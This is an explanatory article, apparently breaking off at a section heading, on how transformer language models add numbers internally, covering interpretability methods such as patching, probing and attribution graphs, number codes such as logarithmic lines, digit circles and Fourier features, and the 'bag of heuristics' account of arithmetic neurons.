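# How Transformer Language Models Do Arithmetic Internally

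## How a transformer answers a sum, and how researchers look inside

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one piece at a time. Given the text "36+59=", a capable model can continue it with "95" without writing out any working or using a calculator. Developers specify how a model learns, and training then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts its training text well. The ability to add forms somewhere among those weights, without anyone programming it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained network does internally. Arithmetic suits this research because each question has exactly one right answer and researchers can compare the network's method with a familiar procedure.

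Researchers have described how models add in four ways. A model may combine many rules of thumb, each of which favours some answers over others. It may place numbers on circles and add by rotation. It may combine a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. Or it may work digit by digit, approximating the carry. None of these is the method schools teach, and researchers disagree about whether they are four mechanisms or several descriptions of one.

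### The schoolbook algorithm

To add 36 and 59 on paper, a child starts at the right. Six and nine make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. Three and five make 8, the carried 1 makes 9, and the answer is 95. The procedure needs only a table of single-digit sums and memory for one carried digit, and it works for numbers of any length, since a longer sum just takes more steps. The steps have a fixed order, because the tens digit of the answer isn't settled until the ones column is done.

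A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has no such loop. It sends the text through a fixed stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with downloadable weights that is used in much of this research, has 32. One run from the input to the next piece of text is called a forward pass, and it goes through the same number of layers for 2+2 as for 36+59.

### Following "36+59=" through the layers

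The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and writes. Llama 3 splits "36+59=" into "36", "+", "59" and "=". It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers learned during training that encodes information about the token. For a number, this includes its position in repeating cycles, such as the cycle of last digits.

From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A layer that receives the vector h computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and passes on h′ + MLP(h′), where Attn and MLP are its two working parts. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Because each layer only adds, the final vector equals the starting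 vector plus everything the layers added. A researcher can therefore separate this sum into each component's contribution.

Attention heads, the units that make up the Attn part, move information between positions. At the "=" position, a head computes a weight for each position so far, reads from the positions with high weights, and adds what it has read to the vector at "=". Heads cannot read from later positions, so the vector at "36" never receives anything from "59" and the addition cannot happen there. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the information it needs for the answer has to reach "=".

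The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, and each has thousands of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at "=" into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and if the computation has worked, the token "95" gets the highest one.

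### What the model receives as a number

Llama 3 has one token for each number of up to three digits. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives each digit its own token. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) documents as much variation among earlier models. GPT-3's vocabulary was built from text statistics, so 710 might have its own token and 711 might not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, while Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Llama used single digits.

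This changes the task. For Llama 3 the answer "95" is a single token, so one forward pass has to produce the tens and ones digits together by picking one candidate out of about a thousand. The input isn't split into digits either, so the network has to learn from its training text that the token "36" shares a ones digit with "46" and a tens digit with "35".

Qwen receives the columns but has to write the answer from left to right, while the schoolbook algorithm works from right to left. To write the "9" before the "5", it must compute that 6 and 9 add up to at least ten one token before it writes the last digit of their sum. The difficulty is clearer in longer sums, such as 4445+5554, which is 9999, and 4446+5554, which is 10000. A difference of one in the last place changes every digit of the answer and adds another, and the model must write the leading digit first.

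GPT-3.5 split numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so the chunks of an answer did not always line up with those of the operands. For example, it received 8302080 as 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 as 352, 945 and 6, but had to produce their sum, 11831536, as 118, 315 and 36. Putting commas in the numbers forces splits that do line up, such as 8, 302, 080, and this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% in Singh and Strouse's tests. A mechanism that researchers find in a model that uses one token for each whole number may therefore have no counterpart in a model that uses one for each digit.

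### Answering at once, writing out working, calling a calculator

Models can arrive at 95 by three routes that people often confuse. A model that answers at once runs one forward pass for each token of the answer and writes no intermediate steps. A model that writes out its working ("6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1") feeds each token it writes into the next pass, so it can use more passes for a longer sum and follow the schoolbook algorithm step by step. A model with a calculator writes an instruction to other software, which does the addition in place of the network and inserts the result into the text.

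In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction between reasoning "in its head", within the forward pass, and thinking out loud in a written chain of steps. The four accounts concern answers the model gives immediately, so an assistant that correctly answers a twenty-digit multiplication after a page of working, or with a tool, provides little evidence about them.

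### Five methods and their limits

All the methods below require access to the network's internal values, so researchers have worked mainly on models with public weights, most of them small by 2026 standards. The main exception is Anthropic's work on its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024.

Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with the value that the same component had on a different prompt. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, did this on GPT-NeoX-20B with pairs of sums such as 78+62 and 78+93. They ran the second sum and stored the output of one attention layer at the last position. Then they ran the first sum with the stored output in place of the layer's own. If probability moves from 140 towards 171, the layer was carrying information about the second operand. They concluded that attention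 in layers 12 to 19 brings the input to the last position. When the other prompt was 78−62, which differs only in the operator, a swap at layer 14 cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the difference between the two prompts. A component that registers "this is a sum" behaves the same way on 78+62 and 78+93, so the experiment will miss it. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the direction of copying also matters. Copying from a wrong run into a right one tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while copying from the right run into a wrong one tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In a sum, a component can easily be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a researcher runs 21+17 and copies in only the component that carries the first operand of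 36+59. The network now holds 36 and 17, so it should move toward 53 instead of restoring 95. The component looks unimportant, although corrupting it in the original run would have made the answer wrong. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, so a finding about two-digit sums may not hold for six-digit ones.

Ablation removes a component by setting its output either to zero or to its average. The average is slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used ablation to test a circuit, a subset of components that they believed did the arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over all their arithmetic prompts and measured the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score.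 On a scale where 0 is the network with every component averaged and 1 is the intact network, the circuit reached 0.96 across the four basic operations. This is strong evidence that the circuit suffices, but the test covered only sums that the model already got right, and the averages preserved the general information that all arithmetic prompts share.

Researchers also run the opposite experiment, disabling one component and measuring how much performance drops. This can understate the component's importance, because some networks contain backup components that become active when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the drop.

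A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from the network's internal values. Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and position in Llama 3 8B to pick the answer from 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The probe shows that the answer is present at layer 16, but not that the model uses it from there. For example, 36 is a perfect square, and a probe might be able to read this from the vector at "36", even though squareness plays no part in adding 59. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) makes the general point that probing cannot determine whether the network needs a property for its task. Powerful probes carry another risk. If both operands are in the vector, a probe with enough capacity can learn to add them, so it may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from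 the model. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records this worry about complex probes, which is one reason researchers prefer linear ones, as Nikankin and colleagues did. However, a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. To show that the network uses the information a probe has found, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

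The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the vector at an intermediate layer, as though the network had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens, with no extra training. On prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", Baeumel and colleagues found that number tokens began to gain probability in GPT-NeoX-20B around layer 9, while the correct result emerged around layers 35 to 40 and rose sharply in the last layer, the 44th. When the operands and results were below 100, the correct result appeared as early as layer 26.

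The lens assumes that intermediate vectors are already in the format that the output step expects, and often they are not. Partly for this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), classes the lens's readings as correlational. For example, in 64% of cases in the arithmetic results, only one of the two operands ever appeared as the top token after an attention layer. Addition requires both operands, so the other must have been present in a form that the lens could not detect, as Baeumel and colleagues suppose. The answer, too, may have been present before the lens showed it, and a probe that learns its own translation might have found it sooner.

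Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of the five methods. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. An attribution graph shows which features are active on one prompt and how strongly each affects later ones, from the input tokens to the answer. On "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph included features for an operand that ends in 6. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed those features in the model itself, its answer changed from 95 to 98, keeping the same tens digit.

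That last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, not the original. The substitute is imperfect, and its differences from the original appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also keeps attention fixed at its values for that prompt, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses and report that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is the quarter the published examples come from.

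### The first map of the circuit

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) were the first to map where arithmetic happens in a language model, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They mainly studied GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights. They gave it two solved examples, followed by a question such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", and used only numbers up to 300 so that each was one token. Then they patched every attention and MLP layer at every position, replacing its output with the output from the same question about other numbers.

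Let r be the answer to the question that supplies the patch and r′ the answer to the question that receives it. With P for the probability before patching and P* for the probability after, they scored each component by

IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ].

The score, which they call the indirect effect, is high when the patch shifts the model from its own answer towards the other one. Scores were high at the operands in the first MLP layer, and at the last position in attention in layers 11 to 18 and in the MLP layers around layer 20.

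A component can score high by carrying either the operands or the result, since a new pair of operands normally changes both. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs with different operands and the same sum, such as 25+7 and 14+18. This restriction should lower the scores only of components that carry the result. The pattern in the attention layers stayed much the same. At the last position, the MLP layers in the second half of the network fell from 40.2% to 4.4% of the total effect of all MLP layers, measured on a logarithmic scale. The same drop appeared in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic, and in GPT-J when the numbers were spelled out as words.

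Two comparisons suggest that these late layers respond to calculation and not just to numbers. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to repeat a number from a prompt saying how many of two things Paul has, and 4.2% for factual questions. Pythia 2.8B could solve sums with three operands only after further training, and then with about 40% accuracy. As it gained this skill, the late layers' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

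The outline has held up in later work. Nikankin and colleagues found the same layout in Llama 3 8B, and also found that very few attention heads matter and that each of these copies from a single position. Baeumel and colleagues found the division of labour between attention and MLP layers in GPT-NeoX-20B but not in GPT-2 XL, which cannot do these sums. There is less evidence for models that read numbers digit by digit. LLaMA was the only such model family in the 2023 study, and Stolfo and colleagues tested it only on problems with one-digit answers because longer answers would have spanned several tokens. With one-digit answers, a model never has to write a leading digit before working out the carry into it.

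The map also shows where the computation happens, but not how. Attention brings the operands to the last position, and later MLP layers produce the answer, but the model could be recalling memorised sums or using a general method of addition. To distinguish between such possibilities, researchers had to examine how the operands are represented when they arrive and what individual neurons do with them.

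## How language models represent numbers

Attention copies an operand to the "=" position as a pattern spread over thousands of vector entries, and that pattern limits what the later layers can compute. If the pattern encoded only the rough size of 59, for example, no later layer could compute that 36+59 ends in 5.

Researchers have found three codes for numbers in a model's internal vectors. A line code orders numbers by size along one direction. A digit code stores each decimal digit separately. A circle code places numbers around a loop with a fixed period. With a period of 10, for example, all numbers ending in 7 share one point. A vector with 4,096 entries has room for all three codes, so evidence for one is not evidence against another.

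### Size along a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers two to ten digits long. They trained linear probes to predict the numbers being added from the model's residual stream vectors. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it succeeds only if the vector moves steadily in one direction as the number grows. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, including the first.

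"Linearly" here refers to the logarithm of each number. Zhu and colleagues trained the probes to predict log₂(x) because the numbers varied so much in size. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so consecutive small numbers are farther apart than consecutive large ones.

Whether models appear to space numbers this way depends partly on how the spacing is measured. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. The factor is 10 if the spacing is even and 1 if it is logarithmic. Along the direction in which the vectors vary most, the factor was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models, although in one of them, LLaMA 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order. Along a direction chosen to track the numbers' values as closely as possible, it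 ranged from 1.15 to 14.87.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between whole vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, instead of choosing a direction. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing at every layer in the second half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The fit was so good that Cacioli skipped a planned search for periodic codes. That search would have found little anyway, because all but one of the test numbers from 10 upwards end in 0.

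A size line alone isn't precise enough for exact addition. The probes in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came within 1% of the true number less than half of the time at every layer, and for 5,678, a 1% margin is about 57. More flexible probes did no better. Either the models store numbers imprecisely, which is hard to reconcile with their correct answers, or they store the exact value in another form.

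### Errors that are close in digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts by examining the errors that language models make in addition. The correct answer to 132+238+324+139 is 833. A system that added approximate values should give a close answer, such as 831 or 834, but language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are further from 833 and have only one wrong digit. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, and often not the last one.

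When Llama 3 8B was asked which of two numbers was larger, their closeness in value made little difference to how often it was right. For pairs that differed in one digit, its accuracy was 94% when that was the ones digit, 97% for the tens digit and 92% for the hundreds digit. If the model represented numbers as points on a line ordered by size, 121 and 122 should be harder to tell apart than 121 and 821.

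These errors don't settle how the model stores its operands, since a slip in one digit could also happen during the calculation or when the model produces the answer. Levy and Geva therefore probed the vectors directly. For each digit t in base b, they trained a linear probe to output a point on a circle,

circle_b(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)],

and read the digit from the angle. They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. In base 10 the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, on average over the layers after the first few. Base 5 came second, at 67% and 72%, perhaps because its cycles of 5, 25 and 125 fit evenly into cycles of 10, 100 and 1,000. All other bases stayed at or below 16%, and an attempt to read the whole value from one large circle succeeded at most 1% of the time.

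The result is more surprising for Llama 3, which receives 375 as a single token, than for Mistral, which receives one digit per token. Levy and Geva suggest that models may store digits separately because this resists noise. A 1% error turns a stored value of 120 into 121, but neighbouring digits on a circle are 36° apart, so a small error still rounds to the right digit.

Traces of both codes appear in models' output. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that when models judged how similar two integers are, their judgements combined logarithmic distance with the number of character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other.

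### The number 17 on four circles

A circle of period T represents the number n as the point (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)). Adding 1 to n moves the point 1/T of a turn, so adding T brings it back to where it started. The point's position therefore depends only on the remainder of n divided by T.

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Other numbers at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | all odd numbers |
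| 5 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 7, 27, 37 and so on |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 117, 217 and so on |

Together, the circles narrow down which number up to 999 is represented, although no single circle can identify a number such as 17. An odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7, so the circles with periods 2 and 5 fix the last digit. The circle with period 100 adds the tens digit. A model needs a circle with a longer period or the size line to distinguish 17 from 117.

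Circles with short periods also separate neighboring numbers more clearly than circles with long periods. From 17 to 18, the point moves 36° on the circle of period 10 but only 3.6° on the circle of period 100. If the point's position is slightly off, the circle of period 10 can still give the exact last digit, while the circle of period 100 shows only roughly where the number lies.

The digit code and the circle code are hard to tell apart. For the ones digit, they are identical. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's probe is meant to map all numbers from 10 to 19 to one point, while a circle of period 100 spreads them over a tenth of a turn. But a linear probe can rotate that circle by 0.045 of a turn, after which each of the ten numbers lies closest to the point for the digit 1. So a model with smooth circles of period 10, 100 and 1,000 could pass the same test as one that stores three separate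 digits.

To find circles without choosing their periods in advance, researchers use a Fourier transform over the integers. Take one entry of each number token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it at the start, and write down its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. The result is a jagged curve. The Fourier transform measures how much of each regular wave the curve contains. For period 10, it multiplies the curve by a wave that repeats every ten numbers and adds up the products. If the entry tends to be high for numbers ending in 7 and low for numbers ending in 2, the products accumulate. If it has nothing to do with the last digit, they largely cancel. In symbols, with e(n) for the embedding of n and N for the number of integers,

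F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πin/T),

where i is the square root of −1. The squared length of F(T) is the power at period T, summed over all entries of the vector. A period with much more power than its neighbours shows up as a spike, and researchers call such periodic components Fourier features.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that number embeddings have strong periodic components with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2.5 completes two cycles in five steps, so on whole numbers it also repeats every five. Later research combined the circles that represent periodic components with the line that represents a number's size into a single code, the generalized helix. *Close enough?* (2026) lists this helix as causally implicated in addition.

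### Decoding the exact number

If a number's exact value sits on circles, a probe that fits a straight line will miss it. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe that compares each embedding with a fixed set of sine and cosine waves and picks the best match among the integers from 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding in a model, so they tested the probe on numbers left out of its training data. It decoded them almost perfectly across most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 72 billion weights. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers.

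Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B shows little of the wave pattern in its embeddings, and the probe performs poorly on them. Yet it gets only 0.05% of sums of two numbers below 500 wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. A model can therefore add accurately without a clean wave pattern in its embeddings. OLMo 2 32B may encode numbers differently, or its early layers may build the circles from embeddings that lack them.

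*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, an October 2025 follow-up by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, compared the embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. It also probed every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences about medicine, cooking, dates and quantities. Probe accuracy exceeded 90% in most cases and dropped mainly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others, which makes sense if each layer adds to a shared residual stream without rewriting the number.

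For numbers of several tokens, the value of the second-to-last token could also be read from the vector at the last token, with 99% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for numbers longer than three tokens.

"Universal" overstates this result, because Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion weights, including OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception. They also found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts failed on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. Most research on arithmetic uses bare sums, so its conclusions may not carry over to numbers in ordinary text.

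### Why different models arrive at the same code

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models of about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text and changed one factor at a time. They measured the spikes in the embeddings, and also whether a linear probe could recover the remainder of a number on division by T. They scored the probe with

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

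which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score.

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every case examined, including word embeddings that predate large language models. They also appeared when Fu and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to a count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A network can therefore acquire the spikes just by learning which numbers are common.

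Recoverable remainders were rarer. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than the transformer. But its κ for the last digit was near zero, compared with 85% for the transformer.

A toy code from the paper shows how this can happen. It assigns each number from 0 to 999 a single value, 5 × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit). If B is 0.03, 17 gets 35.03, all numbers ending in 7 get values between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can read the last digit perfectly. If B is 31, 17 gets 66, which falls between the values for 20 (62) and 21 (67). The best linear probe is then right about 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the spike at period 10 is equally high in both cases, because it depends only on the average value for each last digit, and these averages stay 5 apart.

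Fu and colleagues proved in general that the total power at period T and its overtones, divided by N, equals the variance between the average representations of the T groups of numbers that share a remainder when divided by T. If that power is zero, no linear probe can predict the remainder better than guessing. But however large the power is, a linear probe may still do hardly better than guessing if the representations within each group are scattered enough. Representations with similar spectra can therefore differ greatly in what later layers can easily read from them.

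A model's training data strongly affects what it learns beyond the spikes. Fu and colleagues altered the training text in several ways, none of which eliminated the spikes, and measured how well a probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings.

| What the transformer learned from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in view at a time | 77.2% |
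| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| One number in view at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged for runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number drawn at random, with overall frequencies kept | about 0% |

The words around a number evidently contribute a good deal, as do the other numbers nearby.

Architecture also matters. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did nearly as well as the transformer. The LSTM's κ rose from about zero to 39% when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as transformer layers do. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The transformer reached 85.4% with Muon and 72.1% with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW.

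The tokenizer became decisive when the models learned from sums alone. With three-digit tokens, a model that adds nine-digit numbers must produce each token of the answer as

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

that is, it must start again from 0 whenever the total reaches 1,000. Cycles of 2, 5 and 10 fit evenly into 1,000, and these models developed near-perfect codes for all three. When every number and every total fitted into one token, nothing ever wrapped around, and the probes stayed near chance. The base matters too. Training on sums in base 15 produced codes for remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, so the familiar periods come from the decimal system and not from anything special about neural networks.

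The earlier findings on widely used models still hold despite the warning about spectra. In eight of these models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, linear probes recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. For division by 7, which is not a factor of 10, the probe did no better than chance in Llama 3 8B but reached 84.4% accuracy in DeepSeek-V3. Some large models may therefore represent numbers in ways that research on small ones has missed.

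### Does the model compute with the code?

A model can encode a number internally and still fail to use it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Linear probes on the models' internal vectors picked the larger number in 93% to 99% of cases, but the models answered correctly in only 50% to 70%. Two of the models almost always named the second number. Extra training on the task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so the models could learn to use information they already encoded.

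Similarly, in addition problems, Zhu and colleagues could read an operand at every position after it in the prompt, but patching the positions between the operands and the end hardly changed the answer. Most of these copies apparently play no part in the sum. When they shifted Mistral 7B's vectors at the last position along the size line, toward larger numbers, the answer increased in up to 73% of cases, which shows that the line influences the output. However, they counted any increase as a success, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model gets the exact sum.

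The layer where a number code is clearest may not be the layer where the model uses it. Cacioli shifted Llama 3 8B's vectors along the size direction while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, where logarithmic spacing was weak, these shifts moved the answer about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, they had little more effect than random shifts. The later layers might still use size in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

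To test the digit code, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the code for one digit by half a turn. Rotating the 7 in 375, for example, should change it to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable edit along the size line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the output, but the low exact rate suggests that the model also represents the number in another form or had already passed some of the information on before the edit. Because adding zero only requires copying, the experiment shows that the circles help carry a number to the answer, but not that the model uses them to add.

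Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether repairing number embeddings improves addition. Their probe misread four embeddings in the 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these numbers, only 4 was within the range of operands in their main addition test. About 0.4% of the sums contained it, but those sums accounted for 4.6% of the errors. When they adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on sums involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is direct evidence that embeddings closer to the wave pattern help addition, though it comes from only four tokens.

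When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues moved its internal vectors towards the pattern that their probe reads as the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the researchers supplied the answer, the result shows that later layers can read the wave code, but not that the model calculates with it.

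A stricter test is whether the code is both sufficient and necessary. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, a paper from October 2026, applies this test to small models trained on modular arithmetic, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. It records the MLP activations at the equals sign for every pair of operands and splits them into Fourier components. Five of these components, together with the average activation, were enough to preserve the model's solution, and the model's performance depended on them. However, circles suit modular sums because those sums wrap around by definition. In ordinary addition, such as 36+59, only the last digit wraps around, and the tens digit depends on whether it did.

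## The view that models use a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by running a procedure that works for any pair of numbers or recalling each answer from memory. In their account, a model contains thousands of neurons that act as rules of thumb, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", which holds for 226−68. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of some answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest logit because these increases add up. The word "bag" reflects that the rules combine in no particular order. Memory does play a part, since training has fixed each rule in the weights, but one rule can cover thousands of problems, whereas storing the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 would take 90,601 separate entries.

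### From the circuit to single neurons

The evidence comes from four models without special training in arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was four tokens long, as in "226−68=", with operands up to 300 and a single-token answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched one component at a time with activations from an unrelated prompt, such as "21+17=", and scored the resulting change with Stolfo and colleagues' formula.

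In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads are used in all four operations. They copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand to the last position, with one head for each. The MLP layers do most of the remaining computation.

In the ablation test that kept only this circuit intact, the model scored 0.96, which Nikankin and colleagues call the circuit's faithfulness. The scores by operation were 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. A problem scores 1 only when its correct answer has the highest logit, so an average below 1 means that the circuit alone gets some problems wrong, but the average can't be used to work out how many.

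Nikankin and colleagues applied the same test to single neurons, patching each one in the second half of the network separately, and found that very few had much effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, or 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers. The sets for different operations overlap only partly, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

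### Reading a rule off a neuron

To find out what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation for every pair of operands and plotted the activations as a heatmap, with one operand along each axis. A neuron that fires when the first operand is small produces a band along one edge. A neuron that fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal stripe, because subtractions along a diagonal, such as 226−68, 227−69 and 228−70, have the same result. The researchers then applied the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to see which number tokens' logits it raises most.

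Some neurons promote answers that fit the pattern they fire for, and Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. One addition neuron in layer 31 fires for sums from about 240 to 270, and it most strongly promotes the tokens 254, 255, 253 and 256. A subtraction neuron in layer 30 fires when the operands are equal and mainly promotes 0. In other neurons, the promoted tokens are unrelated to the inputs that make the neuron fire. One addition neuron in layer 16 fires for small operands, yet its top tokens are 922, 169, 322 and 258. This is an indirect heuristic, which encodes information about an operand that later layers can use.

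Most of the heuristics come in a few types.

| Type | Example of when the neuron fires |
|---|---|
| Operand range | The first operand is between 0 and 50 |
| Result range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An operand leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal operands | The two operands are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

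An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, about 9,060 of the 90,601 addition problems satisfy the rule "the sum ends in 7". The procedure picked the 9,060 problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many satisfied the rule. If at least 60% of them did, or about 5,400 problems, it labeled the neuron with that rule. For direct heuristics, it ranked the problems by the neuron's activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron could get several labels. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one, and the rest had patterns that Nikankin and colleagues couldn't interpret.

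### How 158 wins the vote

Apart from a final rescaling, the step from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so the contributions of separate neurons to a logit simply add. If neuron n has activation aₙ and output vector vₙ, and uᵣ is the vector that the output step uses for the answer r, then

contribution of n to the logit of r = aₙ × (vₙ · uᵣ).

The answer to 226−68 therefore depends on the combined effect of neurons that can each promote many possible answers. The table shows which answers four rules would promote. The rule for the range from 150 to 180 comes from a neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in layer 24, and the other three are plausible examples of the types they describe.

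| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | 5 in the tens place | Even | Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 153 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. The range and tens-digit rules leave the numbers from 150 to 159. A number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 ends in 3 or 8, and only 8 is even. No single rule comes close to identifying the answer, and if any one were removed, at least one other number would fit equally well.

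In the real model, the votes are unequal, many neurons may share a rule, and a neuron may not activate on a problem that fits its label. If one type of rule is too weak on a given problem, the model will probably output a runner-up such as 168 or 258, which has one wrong digit. This fits Levy and Geva's finding that most of Llama 3 8B's errors on longer sums affected a single digit.

### Removing the rules

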